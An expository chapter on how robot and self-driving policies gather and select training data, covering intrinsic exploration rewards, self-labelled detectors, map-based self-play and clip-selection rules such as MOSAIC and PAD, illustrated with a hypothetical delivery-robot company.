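Every method so far needs an expert to demonstrate, correct mistakes or supply the drives that a simulator replays. The delivery company could instead let a robot wander around its depot at night and learn from whatever it finds. No operator has to be there, but the robot needs a rule for deciding where to go, and that rule determines which places and situations end up in the data.

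The usual approach is reinforcement learning with an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates from its own experience instead of earning it by making deliveries. Four common rewards are:

- Novelty: the agent divides the floor into cells and receives $1/\sqrt{n}$ for entering a cell for the $n$th time.
- Prediction error: the agent predicts its next observation and receives the squared difference between the prediction and what it then observes. Researchers often call this curiosity.
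- Disagreement: the agent trains several prediction models and receives the variance of their predictions.
- Coverage: the agent receives $A_t-A_{t-1}$, the floor area it has just seen for the first time.

Novelty and coverage depend only on where the agent has been, whereas prediction error and disagreement are forms of active collection because they depend on what the agent's current models have learned.

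### A walk through the depot

Suppose the depot has five rooms in a row: a workshop, an office, a lobby, a narrow passage and a packing hall. Each room counts as one cell, and the robot sees the whole room when it enters. It starts in the lobby and happens to explore the workshop end first.

| Step | Room entered | Visit | Novelty reward | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | 1st | 1.00 | 12 m² |
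| 2 | Workshop | 1st | 1.00 | 12 m² |
| 3 | Office | 2nd | 0.71 | 0 |
| 4 | Lobby | 2nd | 0.71 | 0 |
| 5 | Passage | 1st | 1.00 | 3 m² |
| 6 | Packing hall | 1st | 1.00 | 100 m² |

The novelty rewards add up to 5.41. Going back and forth between the office and the workshop for the last four steps would have given a total of only 4.57, because each repeat visit brings a smaller reward. The coverage reward also gives a higher total for crossing the building, but it is zero for steps 3 and 4. A robot that has never seen the hall therefore gets no signal that walking back is worthwhile, and in a real building the walk could take hundreds of steps.

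Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2020), in *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, found this problem in large buildings. Their remedy, smooth coverage, still rewards the agent for areas it has seen before, but less. They trained agents in simulated copies of real buildings and tested them in copies of other buildings. Smooth coverage worked best in small, cluttered homes and offices, while novelty worked best in larger, more open buildings. In the larger buildings, the novelty agent visited 62 per cent as much area as the best agent that knew the layout in advance, compared with 52 per cent for smooth coverage and 32 per cent for prediction error. In one of them, only the novelty agent got through a narrow corridor and explored both sides.

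Rewarding novelty creates its own bias towards large rooms. If cells are half a metre wide, a hall of 100 square metres has 400 cells and a passage of three square metres has 12. The agent gets the most reward by visiting all cells about equally often, so it spends about 33 times as long in the hall as in the passage. If it records an image at every step, the hall also supplies about 33 times as many training images, although a delivery robot most needs practice in the passage.

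A robot exploring for coverage neglects the passage too, since there is little floor to see there. It favours doorways and corners with a wide view, so it may see the whole hall without ever approaching the shelves.

### Television screens and sudden movements

Rewarding an agent for prediction error can lead to the noisy-TV problem. A screen of random static is always unpredictable, so the agent can keep earning rewards by watching it without learning anything. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes still reached the goal consistently. A robot on Newtown's pavements could similarly fill its storage with pictures of pigeons or a flickering advertisement.

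Rewarding an agent for disagreement between models, instead of for prediction error, reduces its attraction to random noise. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). With enough data, every model predicts 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 but the variance between the models falls to almost zero. However, this reward can miss confident errors, just as an uncertainty-based handover can.

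Another option is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible noise and discount it. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a television greatly reduced the number of states that a prediction-error agent visited in a simulated building, but hardly affected an agent that did this. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards learning progress instead. If practice with doors reduces the prediction error from 0.5 to 0.2, the agent earns 0.3. It earns nothing for watching the pixel, because that error stays at 0.25.

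Prediction error also favours large movements, even when nothing in the scene is random, because they change the view more and are harder to predict. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, corrected for this in simulated robot arms that gathered images to train their own vision. A second model estimates the error $b$ to expect from each movement, and the reward for an actual error $e$ is

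$$\max\big(0,\ \log e-\log b\big)$$

A fast swing with an error of 0.8 receives no reward if the expected error was 0.8, while a slow movement with an error of 0.2 receives a reward of 0.69 if the expected error was 0.1.

The baseline was a vision model trained by an arm that only looked for images it could not yet reconstruct. Adding the uncorrected prediction-error reward lowered the reconstruction error by 6.8 per cent, and adding the corrected one lowered it by 14.5 per cent. Random movement raised it by 25.9 per cent. The test used 3,000 images from random arm positions, so it measures how well the arm learned to see, which may not carry over to how well it acts. A wheeled robot with the uncorrected reward might well spend its time spinning around, collecting views it would rarely have on a delivery.

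### Gathering its own training pictures

Exploration can also improve the object detector that a navigation policy relies on. In *Semantic Curiosity for Active Visual Learning* (Chaplot, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the agent looks for objects that its detector labels inconsistently. It keeps a floor map with one layer for each type of object and marks every cell where the detector reports that type. The reward is the number of new marks. If a sofa covers 20 cells, the agent earns 20 when the detector first labels it a sofa, and another 20 if the detector labels it a bed from the other side. The agent earns nothing for seeing the sofa again with a label it already has.

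The researchers trained exploration policies in 72 simulated buildings and used each policy to gather 75,000 images in 50 others. They gave the detector the correct labels for all of these images, then tested it in 11 more buildings. The score is average precision, out of 100, and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one enough. The exploration figures come from a separate set of buildings.

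| Exploration rule | Area explored | Objects detected | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 31.7 |
| Random actions | 4.8 | 83 | 37.4 |
| Prediction error | 6.8 | 112 | 37.3 |
| As many detections as possible | 6.1 | 382 | 35.3 |
| Coverage | 10.0 | 204 | 36.6 |
| Coverage with a separate route planner | 11.5 | 232 | 38.5 |
| Semantic curiosity | 9.7 | 292 | 40.0 |

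Random actions gained 5.7 points and semantic curiosity gained 8.3, so most of the improvement came from simply having labelled images of this kind of building. The agent that sought as many detections as possible did worse than the random one, probably because it could keep looking at the same cluttered scene. Chaplot and colleagues report each method's best score without a measure of spread, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

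Semantic curiosity skews the data towards difficult views by design. The original detector scored 39 on images gathered this way, 44 on images from random actions and 51 on images from coverage. Many of the difficult views probably show objects from odd angles or partly hidden. These views seem to have helped on test images from random positions, but a robot that normally sees chairs from the doorway might benefit less.

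Labelling 75,000 images is expensive. *SEAL* (Chaplot, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) avoids this human labelling by rewarding the agent for finding the opposite kind of view, one in which the detector is at least 90 per cent confident. The agent builds a three-dimensional map, gives each object the label the detector is most confident in, and copies that label to every image in which the object appears. If the detector recognises a chair from the front, it can then learn what that chair looks like from behind.

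In buildings absent from training, this raised the detector's score from 34.8 to 40.0. One 300-step exploration of each test building raised it to 41.2, and a robot using that detector found its target object 62.7 per cent of the time, up from 54.4. The exploration rule mattered here too. With the same labelling method but random actions, the detector scored only 35.4. But the method amplifies confident mistakes. If the detector confidently labels a scooter as a bicycle, the method applies that label to the scooter in every image. It also cannot teach the detector about an object that the detector doesn't recognise from any angle.

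Crassous, Kabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Active Learning under Limited Annotation and Navigation Budget for Object Detection*, use human labels for only a few images. Their agent explored simulated houses for ten rounds of 400 steps each and could request labels for 20 images per round. It went to places where it estimated that the detector's predictions would change from one frame to the next, and used the same measure to choose images for labelling.

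Choosing the images with the most detected objects gave about 103 labelled objects per round, compared with 53 for the disagreement measure. But the cluttered images covered object types less evenly, and the detector already did well on them. The disagreement measure led to a more accurate detector with half as many objects to label. It also worked better for navigation than random walking or heading for the nearest unexplored area.

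On recordings from a real four-legged robot in a single room, the advantage over choosing images at random was smaller. Crassous and colleagues tested each detector in the place where its training data came from, so their results show that a robot can adapt to a place by exploring it, but not whether exploring one place would prepare it for another.

### Does wider exploration help in unfamiliar places?

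A policy that learns by reinforcement can also benefit from seeing places it does not need for its current task. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed this on a grid of five by five squares. The agent learned to get from one corner to an adjacent one, and then had to reach the same goal from a third corner. One version mostly took the action it currently thought best, with occasional random ones. The other chose the action with the highest value of

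$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q$ is the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in square $s$, $N$ is how often the agent has tried that action there, $t$ is the total number of steps so far and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Both learned the training route, but only the version with the bonus reliably found the best route from the new corner. Without the bonus, the agent settled on one path and rarely visited the far side of the grid. As with DAgger, the extra experience covers situations that a successful run would never include.

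Jiang and colleagues then tried a more elaborate method on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. Their agent trains several estimates of future reward and explores where they disagree. Its median test score was almost three times that of the algorithm it was built on. Including the game's randomness in the measure of uncertainty made the results significantly worse, the same kind of problem as the noisy television. Some of the gain probably came from learning the training levels better, since exploration helps with that too.

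In these games, the agent can at least practise skills it will need later. It is less obvious why exploring Newtown should help in a district with surfaces Newtown lacks. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) suggest that exploration can break spurious correlations. They trained an agent to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid from the end of each of its four arms, with a different background colour for each start. Along the shortest paths, the colour always indicates the right direction, so the agent can ignore its position, much as a policy might follow Newtown's red cycle lane. An agent that explores the other arms sees the same colour paired with different correct actions.

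The Explore-Go method starts every training run with a random number of exploratory steps, then the ordinary agent takes over and learns from there. On the grid, it handled new colours significantly better than ordinary training, which learned the four original tasks almost perfectly but often failed when the colour changed.

On Procgen, Explore-Go made no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games, may have helped in three and may have done slightly worse in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration agent did not reach enough new situations. In the three games where Explore-Go seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the player stays put. The exploratory steps also used part of the training budget without teaching the main agent anything directly.

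This suggests that the delivery company should start practice runs from awkward places, such as behind a bin or facing a wall. But exploration can break a correlation only if the agent can reach exceptions to it, and Newtown's cycle lane has no exceptions.

### Practising in a new city from its map

A simulator can put the robot in places it has never visited, provided someone has mapped them. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* does this for cars with a method called NOMAD, short for "NO data Map-based self-play for Autonomous Driving". (NoMaD, an earlier navigation policy for mobile robots, is unrelated.) It adapts a policy from one city to another as follows:

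1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on human driving in the source city.
2. Place simulated cars and destinations on a lane-level map of the target city, using its speed limits and traffic density.
3. Let copies of the policy drive all the cars. Each car earns 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
4. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the original.

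The map and the simulated traffic replace the target-city demonstrations. The penalty keeps the driving human-like, since the reward alone would allow a car to jerk and swerve its way to the destination. Training maximises

$$J_{\text{reward}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

where $\pi^0$ is the source-city policy, $\pi_\theta$ the adapted one, and $\lambda=0.08$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is large when the adapted policy gives a low probability to actions that the original considers likely. For example, reducing an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 contributes $0.5\ln(50)\approx1.96$.

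The main experiment moved a policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. In the closed-loop test, success meant reaching the destination in time, and realism measured how closely the driving resembled recorded human driving in Singapore.

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston policy, zero-shot | 42% | 0.680 |
| Behaviour cloning on 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
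| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

The ranges cover several versions of the adapted policy, because versions that succeeded more often were slightly less realistic. The car left the road in 0.9 per cent of runs, down from 36.0 per cent, so a large part of the policy's problem was a lack of practice on Singapore's road layouts.

The comparison with Singapore demonstrations is less impressive than it looks, because 3,200 scenes of nine seconds each amount to only eight hours of recordings, whereas NOMAD trained for a billion simulated steps. Reinforcement learning also corrects faults of cloning that have nothing to do with the city, so the fairest test of the map is a comparison with a policy trained by the same kind of self-play in Boston. That policy improved on the zero-shot policy, but its success in Singapore levelled off well below NOMAD's, so practising on the target map does seem to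 matter. Adding the Singapore demonstrations to self-play on the Singapore map brought only a modest further improvement.

NOMAD's final policy still depends on human driving data from the source city. Self-play in Singapore without the Boston policy succeeded almost every time but produced less realistic driving. Someone also has to make and maintain a lane-level map of the target city, and gaps in that map bias the sampling. The maps in this experiment missed some kerbside parking and access areas, so the policy had too little practice there. A company could choose a version of the policy by success rate alone, but it would need some local recordings to check realism.

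The simulated road users add a different bias. They are all copies of the policy, so it can learn to rely on other drivers giving way exactly when it would. The main test used copies too, so it would probably not reveal this fault. The penalty may lead the policy to drive in Singapore as it would in Boston wherever the map gives no reason to change, and maps do not show local customs such as flashing headlights to let someone in. The simulator also leaves out camera errors and detailed vehicle dynamics, and the researchers do not claim that the policy is ready for real roads.

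These biases would be more serious on a pavement. A robot trained in a simulated Oldtown full of delivery robots would learn to negotiate with other delivery robots, all the same width and none pushing a pram. The simulation would need pedestrians who sometimes stop without warning, walk three abreast or refuse to move, and the company would have to record real pedestrians to find out how often they do these things.

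## Choosing which recordings to train on

The delivery company now has recordings from operators, takeovers and its robots' own wandering, but it can rarely use all of them. Someone may have to draw a box around every pedestrian before a clip can be used for training, and every extra hour of recordings slows training. Even without these limits, training on recordings that mostly show straight, empty pavement would produce a policy fitted mostly to those conditions.

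The company therefore has to pick a fixed number of clips, its budget, so that the resulting policy drives as well as possible. It cannot try every combination, since there are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to pick just 20 clips from 100. Instead it needs a rule for guessing which clips are worth having:

- Random selection gives every clip the same chance, so it copies the pool's sampling bias.
- Uncertainty selection takes the clips on which the current policy is least sure what to do.
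- Diversity selection takes clips unlike those already chosen. The usual method, coreset, repeatedly adds the clip furthest from its nearest neighbour in the training set, measured in the network's internal features.
- Mixture selection divides the pool into domains, such as cities, and decides how many clips to take from each.
- Influence selection estimates how much training on a particular clip would change the policy's performance.

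Suppose each clip's features are reduced to a single number. The training set has clips at 1 and 2, and the pool has clips at 2.1, 5 and 9. Coreset takes the clip at 9 first, then the one at 5, and leaves the near-duplicate at 2.1 until last. If the pool also had a clip at 50, coreset would take it first, even if it showed only a plastic bag over the lens.

### How the driving score works

Several recent studies of these rules measure success by EPDMS, usually on the NAVSIM v2 benchmark. The policy sees one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. As *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains, a simulator then drives a car along the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This is halfway between an open-loop and a closed-loop test, because the simulator shows the consequences of the plan but the policy cannot react to them.

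The score has nine parts, each between 0 and 1:

| Part | What it checks | Role |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is to blame | Multiplier |
| DAC | The car stays in the drivable area | Multiplier |
| DDC | It does not drive the wrong way | Multiplier |
| TLC | It obeys traffic lights | Multiplier |
| EP | Progress, relative to an estimate of what is safely possible | Weight 5 |
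| TTC | No collision is imminent if everyone keeps their speed and heading | Weight 5 |
| LK | It stays near the middle of its lane, except at junctions | Weight 2 |
| HC | The motion is smooth, given how the car was already moving | Weight 2 |
| EC | Successive plans have similar acceleration and jerk | Weight 2 |

For each scene,

$$\text{EPDMS}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot DDC\cdot TLC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,LK+2\,HC+2\,EC}{16}$$

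and researchers usually report the average over all scenes, multiplied by 100. A plan with progress of 0.9 that fails only EC scores $(4.5+5+2+2+0)/16\approx0.84$. If it also leaves the drivable area, it scores zero, however smooth it was.

According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a filter also compares each part of the policy's score with the human driver's result. If the human broke the same rule in the recording, the policy gets full marks for that part. This avoids penalising a policy for crossing a line to get round a parked lorry, but it also means a policy can get full marks for repeating a human's bad habits.

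*DriveFuture* (2026) notes that an early version of the official code left this filter out. In *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one planner scores 86.0 with the old code and 89.5 with the new, which is a large difference. A three-point gap between two papers may therefore come from the code version alone, and only comparisons within a paper are safe.

The standard test set is navtest. A harder one, navhard, adds artificial follow-up scenes and multiplies the scores of the two stages, so 0.6 in each stage gives 0.36. This is why good planners score in the eighties on navtest but around thirty on navhard.

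### Five rules on one pool

In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues compared their mixture method, MOSAIC, with four other rules. They cut recordings from OpenScene, a reduced version of nuPlan, into ten-second clips. They trained a planner, Hydra-MDP, on 1,000 random clips, and it scored 72.0 on navtest. They then used each rule to add clips from the remaining 31,539 and retrained the planner. Chameleon, an earlier mixture method, sets each city's share by comparing the cities' average features.

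| Rule | 250 clips added | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.84 | 75.84 | 80.38 | 82.32 |
| Uncertainty | 70.78 | 71.12 | 73.46 | 75.63 |
| Coreset | 76.26 | 80.46 | 83.63 | 84.49 |
| Chameleon | 72.97 | 79.08 | 82.92 | 84.43 |
| MOSAIC | 77.38 | 81.68 | 84.25 | 85.02 |

MOSAIC scored highest at every budget and needed about a fifth as many clips as random selection to reach the same score. But coreset, a much simpler method, achieved most of that advantage. At 4,000 clips, MOSAIC beat random selection by 3.9 points and coreset by 0.6. Each score is an average over two training runs, with a spread of 0.14 for MOSAIC and 0.36 for coreset, so MOSAIC's lead over coreset is plausible but uncertain.

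The team repeated the experiment on Navtrain, a pool from which the benchmark's makers had already removed trivial driving. The selection rules differed much less there, because the earlier filtering left less room for improvement. With 1,600 added clips, random selection scored 88.62, coreset 89.30 and MOSAIC 90.18. With 2,400, MOSAIC matched a planner trained on all 4,141 clips in the pool.

### Why uncertainty lost to chance

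Uncertainty selection did badly. With 8,000 extra clips, it scored slightly lower than random selection did with 1,000. On Navtrain, it also trailed random selection at every budget, though by less than a point.

The starting planner's main weakness was compliance with the drivable area, on which it scored 83.9. Adding 4,000 randomly selected clips raised this score to 90.5, while uncertainty selection raised it only to 85.1. Uncertainty selection also lowered the progress score from 86.0 to 84.3. The clips it chose therefore did little to help the planner stay on the road, and they made it slower.

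Dimlioglu and colleagues do not establish why these clips were so unhelpful, but the way they measured uncertainty suggests some explanations. Hydra-MDP gives a probability $p_k$ to each of 16,384 ready-made paths, and the rule ranks clips by the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

averaged over the frames. Suppose the planner divides its probability equally between ten paths that differ by a few centimetres. The entropy is $\ln10\approx2.3$, although any of the ten would do. If it is torn between hitting a van and missing it, the entropy is only $\ln2\approx0.7$. The rule would prefer the first clip. An open car park, where many paths are acceptable, could therefore look far more informative than a dangerous junction. This is much like the noisy-TV problem in exploration.

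Repetition may have made the result worse. The clips came from about 1,250 driving sessions, or about 26 per session, and the rule could select ten nearly identical clips of the same confusing street. The team also ranked the pool only once, using a planner trained on 1,000 clips. A company would normally update the ranking as the policy improved, so the result is stronger evidence against this simple version than against selecting clips by uncertainty in general. UAIL, which hands control to a person when the policy is unsure, did well partly because the person then demonstrated something new.

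The smaller loss on Navtrain fits the idea that uncertainty selection was picking useless clips, since Navtrain contained fewer of them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the team also trained the planner differently on Navtrain, adding a training objective that teaches it to predict the rule-compliance scores.

### Dividing a budget between cities

MOSAIC works in three steps:

1. Divide the pool into domains, here Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas, and rank the clips in each by the current planner's EPDMS on them.
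2. Add a few hundred clips from one city at a time, train briefly, and see how much the overall score rises. Use these pilot runs to fit a curve for each city.
3. Fill the budget one clip at a time, always from the city whose next clip promises the largest gain.

The curve for the gain from $n$ clips is

$$\Delta U(n)=a\,(1-e^{-n/\tau})$$

where $a$ is the most the city can ever add to the score and $\tau$ sets how slowly its usefulness runs out. The next clip is worth about $(a/\tau)\,e^{-n/\tau}$.

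In an invented example with two cities, city A can add 6 points and has a scale of 300 clips, while city B can add 8 points and has a scale of 2,000. A's first clip is worth $6/300=0.020$ points and B's is worth $8/2000=0.004$. The rule takes only A's clips until the next one is worth only 0.004, after $300\ln5\approx483$ clips. It then takes clips from both cities, mostly B. A budget of 1,000 clips is split into about 550 from A and 450 from B, and a budget of 4,000 into about 940 and 3,060. The predicted gain at 4,000 is 12.0 points, compared with 11.0 for an even split.

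The real cities followed this pattern. Boston and Singapore resembled city A and supplied most of the first 250 clips. Pittsburgh, which resembled city B, became the main source after about 500 clips, and MOSAIC had used all of the Pittsburgh recordings by about 3,700. Las Vegas was expected to help least, and MOSAIC chose few clips from it until the other cities' recordings had nearly run out. Perhaps the random starting set already contained plenty of Las Vegas. If so, the curves measure what the training set lacks, and a company with a different starting set should expect a different order.

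The right mixture therefore depends on the labelling budget, which a fixed quota doesn't take into account. The delivery company might do best to sample its most varied district if it can label only 300 clips, but a quite different district if it can label 3,000.

The curves are based on little data. For OpenScene, the team ran two pilots per city, with 200 and 400 clips. Two measurements are just enough to determine $a$ and $\tau$, so each curve passes exactly through both points, including their noise, and no data is left to check the fit. The team then extrapolated Pittsburgh's curve far beyond 400 clips. MOSAIC also assumes that the total gain is the sum of the cities' gains. On Navtrain, the predictions were too high by as much as 1.5 points, though this would distort the mixture only if the error differed between cities.

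The MOSAIC paper also contradicts itself about the order in which the first step ranks clips. According to the main text, MOSAIC takes the clips with higher scores first, which would mean clips the planner already handles well. But the ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the method at a time, describes adding the lowest-scoring clips first. The appendix does not resolve this. Lowest first makes more sense, since the planner can learn more from clips on which it fails, and other methods also favour low scores. *FactorDrive* (2026), for example, restricts its last stage of training to 4,910 low-scoring samples, nearly half of which scored zero, out of 103,288. Anyone reproducing MOSAIC would still have to try both orders.

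The direction matters because much of MOSAIC's performance came from ranking. Taking the lowest-scoring clips without regard to city performed about as well as MOSAIC up to 800 clips on Navtrain, and fell behind only with larger budgets. Difficulty is therefore a useful guide if the company measures it by how badly the policy drives, not by how uncertain the policy is. However, scoring a clip this way requires labels for the surrounding traffic. The team tried cheaper substitutes, including the error in copying the human's path, but none gave a similar ranking. The company must therefore still label the pool to use MOSAIC, which saves training time only at large budgets because it requires pilot runs first. At the largest budget, MOSAIC reached coreset's score with 16 per cent less computing.

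How clips are grouped into domains also matters. When they were grouped by automatically written captions ("highway", "crosswalks", "overcast") instead of by city, MOSAIC still scored 89.98 with 1,600 added clips on Navtrain, but Chameleon fell from 89.50 to 86.99, worse than random selection.

### What one clip is worth to one planner

MOSAIC values clips mainly in groups. In *PAD* (Policy-Aware Data Valuation), Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to value each clip separately, and for a particular planner. Their method uses gradients. An example's gradient describes how a small training step on that example would change the planner's parameters, so if two examples have similar gradients, learning from one should also reduce the error on the other.

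1. Train the planner on real data only.
2. Run it on 4,000 other real scenes, the calibration set, and record its EPDMS on each. Convert the scores to $A_j$, the number of standard deviations above or below the average.
3. Compute gradients for every calibration scene and every candidate clip, and compress each to 2,048 numbers.
4. From these, estimate $g_{ij}$, how much learning from clip $i$ would reduce the planner's error in copying the human in scene $j$.
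5. Give each clip the value $\psi_i=\sum_j A_j\,g_{ij}$, keep the clips with the highest values, and retrain the whole planner.

Oddly, this formula makes PAD favour clips that reinforce what the planner already does well, and mark down those that would bring it closer to the human where it does badly. Suppose three calibration scenes have scores of 90, 60 and 30, so that $A$ is 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A clip that helps only in the first scene, with $g=0.5$, is worth $+0.61$, while a clip that helps equally but only in the third scene, where the planner drives badly, is worth $-0.61$. Xu, Guo and colleagues describe this preference as following the gradients associated with stronger behaviour.

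This may suit the pool they used, 208,413 demonstrations that programs generated in simulation. Some of those demonstrations are probably poor, so the main benefit could come from excluding the ones that would make the driving worse. It would suit the delivery company less well if its robot struggled on narrow pavements and PAD discarded the clips that could help.

The team checked the values by sorting the pool into five equal groups and retraining a planner called DiffusionDrive with each group removed in turn. DiffusionDrive scored 84.31 when trained on the full pool.

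| Group removed | Change in EPDMS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest values | +0.70 | +0.24 to +1.16 |
| Second | +1.41 | +0.97 to +1.85 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.52 to +0.42 |
| Fourth | −0.40 | −0.86 to +0.07 |
| Highest values | −1.30 | −1.76 to −0.86 |

The pattern nearly matches what the values predict, and the planner even improved when it lost either of the two lowest-valued groups. However, with only five groups, the rank correlation of −0.9 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. The intervals reflect the choice of test scenes but not the random seed, and the team trained with only one seed. It is also unclear whether the top group taught safer driving. Removing it lowered EC, the consistency of successive plans, by 15 points, and because EC has a weight of 2 out of 16, that is enough to account for the whole drop.

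The main results for DiffusionDrive were as follows:

| Training data | Navtest | Progress on navtest | Navhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 84.8 | 87.6 | 27.9 |
| Real and a random quarter of the pool | 85.7 | 96.7 | 29.2 |
| Real and the whole pool | 85.5 | 96.5 | 31.3 |
| Real and PAD's quarter | 88.3 | 96.6 | 32.9 |

Training on the quarter of the pool chosen with PAD gave higher scores on both tests than training on the whole pool, so for this planner a good selection was better than four times as much data. The gain of 3.5 points over real data alone is harder to interpret, because most of it comes from progress, which rose by nine points and so added about $9\times5/16\approx2.8$ to the score. Progress rose by the same amount with a randomly chosen quarter. Across the team's navtest results, progress is always either about 87 or above 95, and for another planner, LTF, it falls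 from 95.1 to 87.1 when synthetic data is added. Such jumps could come from using two versions of the scoring code. Comparing PAD's quarter with the random quarter avoids this problem, and PAD's scored 2.6 points higher on navtest and 3.7 higher on navhard.

The team also ranked the clips in the same pool by their value to three planners with different designs. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.11. For each pair of planners, about 15 per cent of the clips in at least one top quarter were in both, compared with the 14 per cent expected from two quarters drawn at random.

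Xu, Guo and colleagues conclude that a demonstration has no value apart from the policy that learns from it. They may be right, but very noisy estimates would also produce agreement this close to chance. The removal test covered only DiffusionDrive. Training one planner twice with different seeds and comparing the two rankings would help show which explanation is correct. If those rankings also disagreed, we could infer little about the planners' designs from their differing rankings.

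The best amount of data also differed between planners. DiffusionDrive did best with a quarter of the pool, whereas LTF and the third planner, MeanFuser, did best with three quarters. Training MeanFuser on the full pool raised its average score, but it did worse than before in 51 per cent of scenes, compared with 13 per cent when trained on PAD's quarter. A delivery company that replaced its policy because of a higher average might therefore find that its robots do worse on some streets they used to handle well.

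### Rules built around the planned path

Some selection methods don't require labelling the whole pool because they use data the vehicle already records. *ActiveAD* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) starts with a varied set of clips, then adds clips on which the planner seems to do badly.

For the first batch, they sort clips by weather and light, then by manoeuvre, and then by speed. A category with $n_x$ clips gets a share proportional to $n_x^{\gamma}$. With 900 clips of sunny days and 100 of rainy nights, $\gamma=1$ keeps the shares at 90 and 10 per cent, while $\gamma=0.5$ changes them to 75 and 25. After training on this batch, they give every remaining clip a score that adds up three things:

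- Displacement error: the average distance between the planned path and the one the human drove.
- Soft collision: a term that grows as the planned path gets closer to the predicted path of another road user.
- Agent uncertainty: how unsure the model is about what nearby road users will do.

They label the highest-scoring clips, retrain and repeat. The recording already includes the human's path, so none of the three needs labels in advance.

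*Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces these hand-made criteria with features computed by the driving network. Its method, SEAD, measures how much the features for the road layout and the other road users change from frame to frame, and picks the clips with the largest total change. From each clip it keeps only the longest stretch in which another road user is within five metres. As with the prediction-error reward in exploration, this probably favours fast movement, since a robot waiting at a red light would score close to zero.

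Both teams used nuScenes, a dataset with 700 training scenes of about 20 seconds. With 30 per cent of those scenes, a small planner had these open-loop results:

| Rule | Distance from human path | Collision rate | Collision rate at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 0.70 m | 0.25% | 0.14% |
| Random | 0.78 m | 0.37% | 1.25% |
| Coreset | 0.73 m | 0.54% | 0.27% |
| ActiveAD | 0.68 m | 0.21% | 0.31% |
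| SEAD | 0.61 m | 0.21% | 0.30% |

Random selection did particularly badly at night, presumably because it picked few night scenes. A planner trained on the 30 per cent of scenes chosen by either planning-based rule did about as well overall as one trained on all of them, but had more collisions at night. Coreset, a close second to MOSAIC on OpenScene, led to more collisions here than random selection did, although it led to fewer with 20 per cent of the data.

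These differences are smaller than they look because the validation set has only 150 scenes, with two labelled frames a second. A collision rate of 0.21 per cent is about 13 frames, and 0.25 per cent is about 15. No car drove in the test. ActiveAD also selects clips by displacement error, which is one of the two measures used to judge it.

Simply choosing varied clips may account for much of the benefit. When Jiang, Li and colleagues sorted clips only by weather, light and movement, without measuring changes in the features, the planner had a distance error of 0.67 metres and a collision rate of 0.23 per cent. Adding a rule based on those changes lowered the error slightly but raised the collision rate to 0.31 per cent. The collision rate fell again only after the team also cut each clip to its busiest stretch. The delivery company could sort its clips by weather, light and movement in a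 spreadsheet.

Wei and colleagues choose clips by ranking how much other road users affected the driving. They use the map, the navigation command and the car's current speed to work out where the car would go on an empty road, then compare this path with the human driver's. If the empty-road path covers 20 metres in four seconds but the driver stopped after 8 metres to let a pedestrian cross, the paths end 12 metres apart. If the road was empty, the paths nearly coincide and the clip ranks low. Training on the top 40 per cent of clips gave a clearly better score than training on a random 40 per cent, and the advantage shrank as the share of clips used grew.

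The planner in this test, CausalDrive, may be unusually well suited to this kind of selection. It learns the empty-road path separately, so it gains little from routine clips. A plain cloned policy learns to follow the road from those clips and might perform worse without them. The measure also doesn't distinguish between reasons for departing from the expected path, so avoiding a child and pulling over to answer the phone could rank equally high.

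### What a rule inherits from its scoring set

All these rules except random selection select clips by some standard, and any bias in that standard carries over into the training set. For MOSAIC and PAD, the standard is a driving score on a particular set of scenes.

Suppose the delivery company scores its policy on 1,000 Newtown scenes, of which ten show narrow pavements and the rest show wide ones. One batch of clips would raise the score on narrow pavements by 30 points and change nothing else. Another would raise only the score on wide pavements, by half a point. In Newtown the first batch would add $0.01\times30=0.3$ points to the average score and the second $0.99\times0.5\approx0.5$, so the rule selects the second. In Oldtown, where 40 per cent of the scenes show narrow pavements, the first would add 12 points and the second 0.3. The rule, although applied correctly, would therefore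 select the worse batch for the move to Oldtown.

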